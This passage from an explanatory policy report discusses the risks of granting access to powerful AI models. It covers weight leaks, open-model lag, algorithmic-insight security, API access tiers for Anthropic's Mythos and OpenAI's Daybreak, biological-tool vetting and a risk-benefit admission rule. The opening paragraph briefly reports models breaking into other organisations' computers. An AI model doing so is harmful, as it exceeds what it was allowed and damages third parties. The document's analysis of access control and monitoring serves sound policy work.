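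Thefts of weights that a developer had kept private are harder to find. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts with the backing of some thirty governments, states that no confirmed case was known as of December 2025. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved models breaking into other organisations' computers, not theft of weights. The absence of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would want to keep quiet about it, as might the developer, and closed models valuable enough to attract a state have existed for only a few years.

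### How much sooner a leak makes a model available

A leaked model does the most harm while nothing as capable is freely available. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, tend to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models overall. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If these lags held for every ability, a leak would mainly give people earlier access to abilities that open-weight models would have within a year.

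The size of the effect depends on when the leak occurs. The table is based on the assumption that the lag starts on the day of release, after the developer has used the model internally for six weeks.

| When the weights leak | Months brought forward, with a four-month lag | Months brought forward, with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| First day of internal use | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Day of release | 4 | 7 |
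| Three months after release | 1 | 4 |
| Eight months after release | 0 | 0 |

This gives a rough measure of what a new holder adds. If p is its annual chance of leaking the developer's best model and L is the remaining lead in months, then:

expected months of early availability per year = p × L

A cloud host with a 1% annual risk and a four-month lead adds 0.04 months, or about 29 hours. The same host adds much less if the developer waits three months before sending it the model, because the lead is then only one month. Unlike a published smallpox sequence, which stays dangerous, weights can do less harm if they are shared later, even if the delay does not change the chance of a leak.

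This bound may be wrong for the most dangerous skills. The lag is an average over many tests, so open models could be much further behind on a particular skill. Their developers might leave out hazardous data, as the developers of Evo 2 did with human viruses. An open model of equal general ability would then not replace the leaked one. Some open models may also do better on published tests than in practice, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

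The lag can also change, because it depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish strong models. They could stop for commercial reasons or because a government told them to. A closed model could then stay ahead for years, and the effect of a leak would last longer. A leak can also shorten the lag, because competitors can study the stolen weights, so part of the lead assumed in the calculation may depend on there having been no leaks.

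Four months may be long enough to do harm with a stolen model. Somebody who used one to develop a contagious virus would not need the model afterwards. In cybersecurity, a few months' delay can give defenders time to repair the flaws a new model can find, which is one reason for restricting who gets such models first. A leak at the start of that period would remove most of the benefit.

The argument that others will soon have the same capability is another form of the marginal-risk formula. It has the same weakness, because ten developers who each rely on it may all go ahead. Anthropic recognises part of the problem. Its policy requires approval from its board and from the trust that helps oversee the company when the case for continuing rests largely on such a comparison. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

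### Methods that nobody can keep on one server

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that let a developer build a better model, or the same model for less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to them. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were a year behind the leader's would need 2.8 times as much computing power to match it, and a company two years behind would need eight times as much. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If computing accounted for the whole cost, newer methods could save a company that was a year behind more than $140 million on an equivalent training run.

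A developer cannot lock these methods in one place, because researchers need them to work. They exist in code on many people's computers, in documents and chat messages, and in the memories of researchers and executives. They are often short enough to explain over lunch. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that recruiting or deceiving staff was a highly feasible way to obtain them, even for the least capable class of attacker. Employees also reveal methods by accident in talks and casual conversations, so many leaks would not be insider misuse.

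The report sets out five insight security levels, which it intends as additions to the levels for weights.

| Level | What it asks of a company | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and good industry practice | Minimal |
| 3 | Classified data, separated networks, checks on suppliers and an insider-threat programme | Substantial, but manageable for an ordinary company |
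| 4 and 5 | Isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the organisation operates, and may need government help |

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at Level 4 but its insights only at Level 2, because it expects attackers to target the weights. The higher levels are more burdensome for insights because they restrict conversations as well as access to files.

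The main protection at every level from 2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. Suppose 400 researchers at a company all know a complete training method, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that the full method leaks within five years is 18%. If the company divides the method into four parts and only ten people know all four, the chance that one of those ten leaks it all falls to 0.5%. The other 390 can still leak the part they know, which may be valuable by itself. Researchers also make discoveries by combining ideas, so dividing information too strictly could slow their work.

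Anthropic has taken a small step toward restricting internal access. It used to require that every employee with regular clearance be able to read its full risk reports. Since July 2026 it has required only that at least 200 employees can, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. A real drawback is that fewer staff can now spot mistakes in the company's reasoning about safety.

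A research insight is less useful than a set of weights to someone acting alone, because using a better training method takes large amounts of computing power and skilled engineers. The likely beneficiaries are rival developers and states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some insights might lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. Even so, a leaked method usually can't hurt anyone until an organisation uses it to train a model. It also loses value as other researchers discover the same thing, though this happens more slowly if the leading companies stop publishing.

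### When researchers change employers

A company can acquire research insights simply by hiring, whereas somebody usually decides whether to give a new holder access to pathogens or model weights. An engineer who moves from one developer to another remembers what they learned, and the new employer may benefit without anybody asking for a secret. California, where many of the leading American developers are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Such movement is good for researchers and probably for research, but the number of institutions with a given method can grow without anyone approving it.

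The turnover calculation for a laboratory also applies here, but an AI researcher who joins a competitor is paid to solve the same problems, so their knowledge stays current and useful. A virologist who leaves for an unrelated job may never use a dangerous method again. Most of what the AI researcher brings is general skill, which they have every right to use. Insider misuse occurs only when someone deliberately discloses or takes what they had agreed to keep confidential, though even the person involved can find it hard to distinguish general skill from confidential information.

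The clearest cases fall under trade-secret law. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to the US Department of Justice, he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres between May 2022 and April 2023, and secretly took roles at two Chinese technology companies. In August 2025, the developer xAI sued another engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

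Prosecution may deter some people, but it comes after the information has been taken. Ding's verdict came almost three years after he finished taking the documents, a long time in a field where methods improve quickly. Both cases involved files, which leave records that a court can examine. Someone who carries a method away in memory leaves much less evidence, so the cases that reach court are probably a poor guide to how often insights spread from one company to another.

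## Letting outside institutions use a dangerous model without giving it to them

An outside institution can query a model without holding its weights, usually through an application programming interface (API), which connects the institution's software to the developer's computers. The developer can log requests, screen the model's answers, and close accounts.

If an institution can use a model without holding a copy of it, nobody there can leak a permanent copy, and access can end completely. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, US export controls made the company's Mythos 5 unavailable in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

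However, an approved user can still misuse the model or share a login with someone who isn't approved. Closing the account doesn't delete answers the user has already saved. If the model has written an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, the exploit will work until people install a fix.

### How access to Mythos grew

Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Their staff could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks).

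Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, for a total of roughly 200. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The potential harm from an attack is a good measure of how much an organisation could benefit from access, but it does little to predict whether staff would misuse that access, so Anthropic relied on separate security requirements to limit that risk.

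On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but approved institutions get it with fewer safeguards. Anyone who bypassed Fable's safeguards might get much the same help without approval. Giving an approved institution access to Mythos therefore adds less to the total risk the easier it is to bypass Fable's safeguards.

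In October Anthropic opened Mythos to applications from security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests and developing exploits | Up to 75 per organisation |
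| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Up to 25 per organisation |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, and reviews each Specialized application with the US government. It is moving the Glasswing organisations to the Specialized tier. If all 200 or so each filled 25 seats, about 5,000 people would have the most permissive access. The total number of people with access across all tiers could be much larger, because the lowest tier has no default limit on staff and the programme's pages don't give a total for the organisations admitted since October.

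The limits on the upper tiers are strict. Administrators count towards the total, and an organisation that exceeds its limit through Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it complies. Staff must use a phishing-resistant login and cannot use API keys, which let anyone who holds them use an account. These rules make it harder to share access by accident, but a determined insider could still run requests for a friend.

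Other controls depend on trusting the organisation. It must attest that it runs background checks on its staff, and its own administrator decides who gets access. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days for safety monitoring, but some organisations are exempt. An insider who works slowly, or whose employer is exempt, may leave few records for investigators.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

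OpenAI began with more users. In April 2026 it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for approved individuals and organisations. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

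Which access tier an institution gets can matter more than whether it is admitted. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. The test measured how often the models complied, not how much damage a user could do, but it suggests that an insider with Red access could get help that the general model nearly always refuses.

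OpenAI checks who its users are, monitors them and requires legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September it has also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, but considers wide access for defenders crucial.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classified as "critical" for cybersecurity. Such a model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported in September that Astra would go first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, then to paying customers within days. But OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber work for a group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue.

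An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders cannot estimate how much risk the group adds without knowing how many institutions and staff it includes.

Partners can also bring in users of their own. OpenAI lets approved partners build its cyber models into products and services for their customers. Anthropic accepts applications for products only if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. If a partner's customers can give the model instructions, a count of approved institutions would understate how many people have access.

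### A reported breach through a contractor

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Glasswing began, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Anthropic did not confirm Bloomberg's account, but said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread further.

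If the report is accurate and the contractor's employee knowingly helped the others, this was insider misuse. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone copied the weights. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. With an API, the developer can limit the damage by closing an account, but only after somebody notices the misuse.

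*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security. Lindner believed that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak became more likely as Anthropic added partners. His reasoning is sound, but this case is weak evidence for it. The breach reportedly came through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so it could have happened even with only five partners. Lindner also claimed that China must already have had access, but this was a guess.

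### Sorting biological tools by risk

Vetting is harder for biological AI tools, which make predictions or designs from biological data, because many come from university laboratories with no security staff. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes rules that such developers could follow. It draws on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity specialists. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels and sets easier conditions for people who use a tool through an API than for those who receive a copy.

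| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may receive a copy | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Covers proteins or genomes from many forms of life, with no experimental testing | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
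| 4: high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to check its predictions | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

A tool belongs at a higher level if someone could easily misuse its capabilities. New experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms can also raise the level. Carter and Butchello recommend that biosecurity experts help assess tools, but recognise that many developers cannot get such help.

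The checks on users become more thorough at each step. A legitimate user might need only a working email address and a link to a relevant institution. Someone who must give a reason for access might also have a video call, show government identification and point to published research. For a specific project, the developer could check the grant documents and call a colleague who knows about the work.

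These checks should stop an impostor but, like laboratory screening, would do little to stop a virologist with a real grant who intends to misuse the tool. Monitoring has to cover that risk. Carter and Butchello suggest starting with simple signs, such as an unusual number of requests, and consider many of the more advanced methods underdeveloped.

The framework lowers the requirements by one level for any tool behind an API. This is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has measured whether an API reduces the risk by the same amount for every tool. The reduction should be largest when misuse takes thousands of requests, because the developer has time to notice a pattern, and much smaller when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

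Strict checks can also exclude legitimate researchers. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one person they interviewed wanted a human, not an automated system, to review applications. Flexible criteria give honest researchers at unknown institutes a fair chance, but also make it easier for an impostor to invent an explanation.

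### When institutions vouch for their own staff

A developer that cannot check thousands of scientists might ask their employers to do it. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) bases such a scheme on the rules that make banks verify their customers and watch for suspicious payments. A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and vouches for the proposed work. The organisation that hosts the model decides which institutions to trust and applies stricter standards to more dangerous tools. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble can lose access for all its staff.

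If a host relies on outside institutions to screen users, a malicious applicant who can choose an institution will choose a careless one. Suppose the host trusts 50 institutions, of which 49 would turn away 90% of malicious applicants and one would turn away only 20%. If malicious applicants are spread evenly, 11.4% get through. If they all apply through the careless institution, 80% do. Most employees cannot change jobs just to get easier access to a model, so 11.4% is closer for people who act on their own, while 80% is closer for a recruiter who can look for an insider at the most careless institution.

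Feldman and colleagues propose two checks in addition to vouching. The host would screen the model's answers for similarity to known pathogens or harmful functions, and would monitor each user's behaviour over time. A person would investigate unusual activity. If screening and monitoring each independently caught half of the malicious users, the share who got through the careless institution and stayed undetected would fall from 80% to 20%.

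But screening and monitoring may fail together. In one of the paper's examples, a scientist working on a flu vaccine produces sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, but a reviewer sees that they fit the declared project, and the work continues. An insider with a genuine vaccine project could use the same explanation to pass both checks. A malicious user whose work did not fit the declared project would be much easier to catch.

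Punishing the whole institution gives managers a reason to vet people carefully, but it could also tempt them to hide a misuse if hundreds of colleagues might lose access because of it. A host could reduce that temptation by treating institutions that report problems promptly more leniently than those that conceal them.

Feldman and colleagues accept that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its agents, and that slow misuse by a real employee would be hard to detect. They write, "No access control system fully solves the insider threat problem." The scheme also cannot cover models that people download and run themselves. Its main advantage is that an employer that monitors its staff knows more about them than the model's developer does.

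### Whether to widen access

Defenders have a strong case for getting these tools early. Anthropic reported that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, and Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 in its Firefox browser. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. A hospital that has to wait for access may face attackers who already have an equivalent tool.

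But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now confirming, disclosing and repairing flaws, rather than finding them. If a new institution finds a thousand flaws that nobody has time to repair, it has also created a list that one of its employees could steal. Public models can also do much of the work, so the benefit of access to a restricted model is only what it adds to what they can do. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, then running on a publicly available model, had helped repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

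Many institutions could get most of this benefit without direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific result, such as a suggested fix, and cannot instruct the model. A user could still misuse information about an unfixed flaw, but could not ask the model to write an exploit for it.

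Outside scrutiny is another reason to give more people access. Independent researchers may notice dangers that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss, and biologists need to test a tool before they can trust its results. Some of this work requires more access than ordinary customers have. A few independent evaluators, like those developers have agreed to embed, could do much of it with a smaller increase in risk than admitting hundreds of institutions. They would have to be free to publish criticism, since a developer that chooses its own evaluators may choose lenient ones.

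Restricted access also gives the developers power over everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security company without access may lose customers to one that has it. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons for refusing an applicant, including doubts about its identity, the legal environment where it operates and having mainly military or police customers. These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and the US government takes part in decisions about the top tier. A foreign hospital might reasonably worry about depending on Anthropic and the US government.

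Adding institutions does not necessarily spread control over the model. If Anthropic approves 150 more organisations, it still controls the model and can remove any of them. Published access criteria and independent appeals against its decisions would constrain the company more, without giving anyone else the ability to misuse the model. The argument for having several developers with comparable models is stronger, because a user rejected by one could go to another. But each developer would hold its own weights, which adds a much larger risk than another customer does.

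Access could also grow far beyond today's programmes. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 of them each had a 0.05% annual chance of misusing the tools, there would be an average of 100 misuses a year. Access on that scale makes sense only if safeguards keep the damage from each misuse small.

### Deciding whether to admit the next institution

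A developer can put these considerations into a simple rule and admit an institution if:

expected benefit per year > marginal risk per year × loss from a misuse

The benefit and the loss must be in the same units, such as millions of pounds of damage prevented or caused. If access adds a risk of 0.05% a year of losing 1,000 units, the expected loss is 0.0005 × 1,000, or 0.5 units a year. An institution should get access if it would prevent more damage than that each year, but not otherwise.

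The figures in the next table are invented. Institutions that join later tend to add less benefit because the most important software makers joined first, and because two institutions that scan the same open-source program will often find the same flaws.

| Candidate | Benefit per year | Marginal risk per year | Benefit needed | Admit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early entrant that makes widely used software | 20 | 0.05% | 0.5 | Yes |
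| Later entrant | 0.8 | 0.05% | 0.5 | Yes |
| Later entrant with weaker security | 0.8 | 0.2% | 2.0 | No |
| Much later entrant | 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.5 | No |
| Much later entrant that receives only finished repairs | 0.15 | 0.005% | 0.05 | Yes |

In the last row, limiting the institution to finished repairs reduces the benefit by a quarter but the risk by 90%. A developer that considered only full access or none would have refused the institution access.

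The more users an institution has, the more benefit it must provide. At the illustrative rate of one misuse per 40,000 people a year, 25 users have a combined annual risk of about 0.06%, and the institution must provide about 0.6 units of benefit. With 75 users, it must provide about 1.9 units. An institution may therefore pass the test with a small team but fail it if it fills every available seat.

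The marginal risk should include any effect on institutions that already have access. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than planned because of high demand. Suppose adding one more institution overloaded reviewers and monitors enough to raise the annual risk at each of 200 existing institutions from 0.05% to 0.0505%. Those increases would add a total of 0.1 percentage points, twice the new institution's own risk, and the benefit needed would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 units.

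Misuse through an API does not release the model, so a second attacker can do as much new harm as the first. The marginal risk in the rule should therefore be the expected number of misuses an institution adds. The two-hundredth institution adds as much risk as the first if both are equally secure.

Under this rule, a developer can also approve many small risks that together are unacceptable. If 200 institutions each have a 0.05% chance of misuse per year, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 9.5%, even if every institution passes the test. When a single misuse could cause a catastrophe, it would be safer for the developer to cap the total risk first. A cap of 5% a year would allow 102 such institutions, and the developer could then choose the ones that bring the most benefit.

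Nobody has a reliable figure for the marginal risk, because these programmes are only months old. If 0.05% could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the benefit needed is between 0.05 and 5 units. Major software makers might provide enough benefit to justify access even at 5 units, but many later applicants would fall within the range, so the decision would depend on the true risk. A developer could start by giving these applicants finished repairs or a few seats, then expand access as it learns how well its monitoring works.

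A developer that does this calculation itself has a reason to underestimate the risk, because it earns money from each paying institution while the victims of an attack bear most of the loss. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. That body could check the developer's figures and include losses that the developer would not bear.
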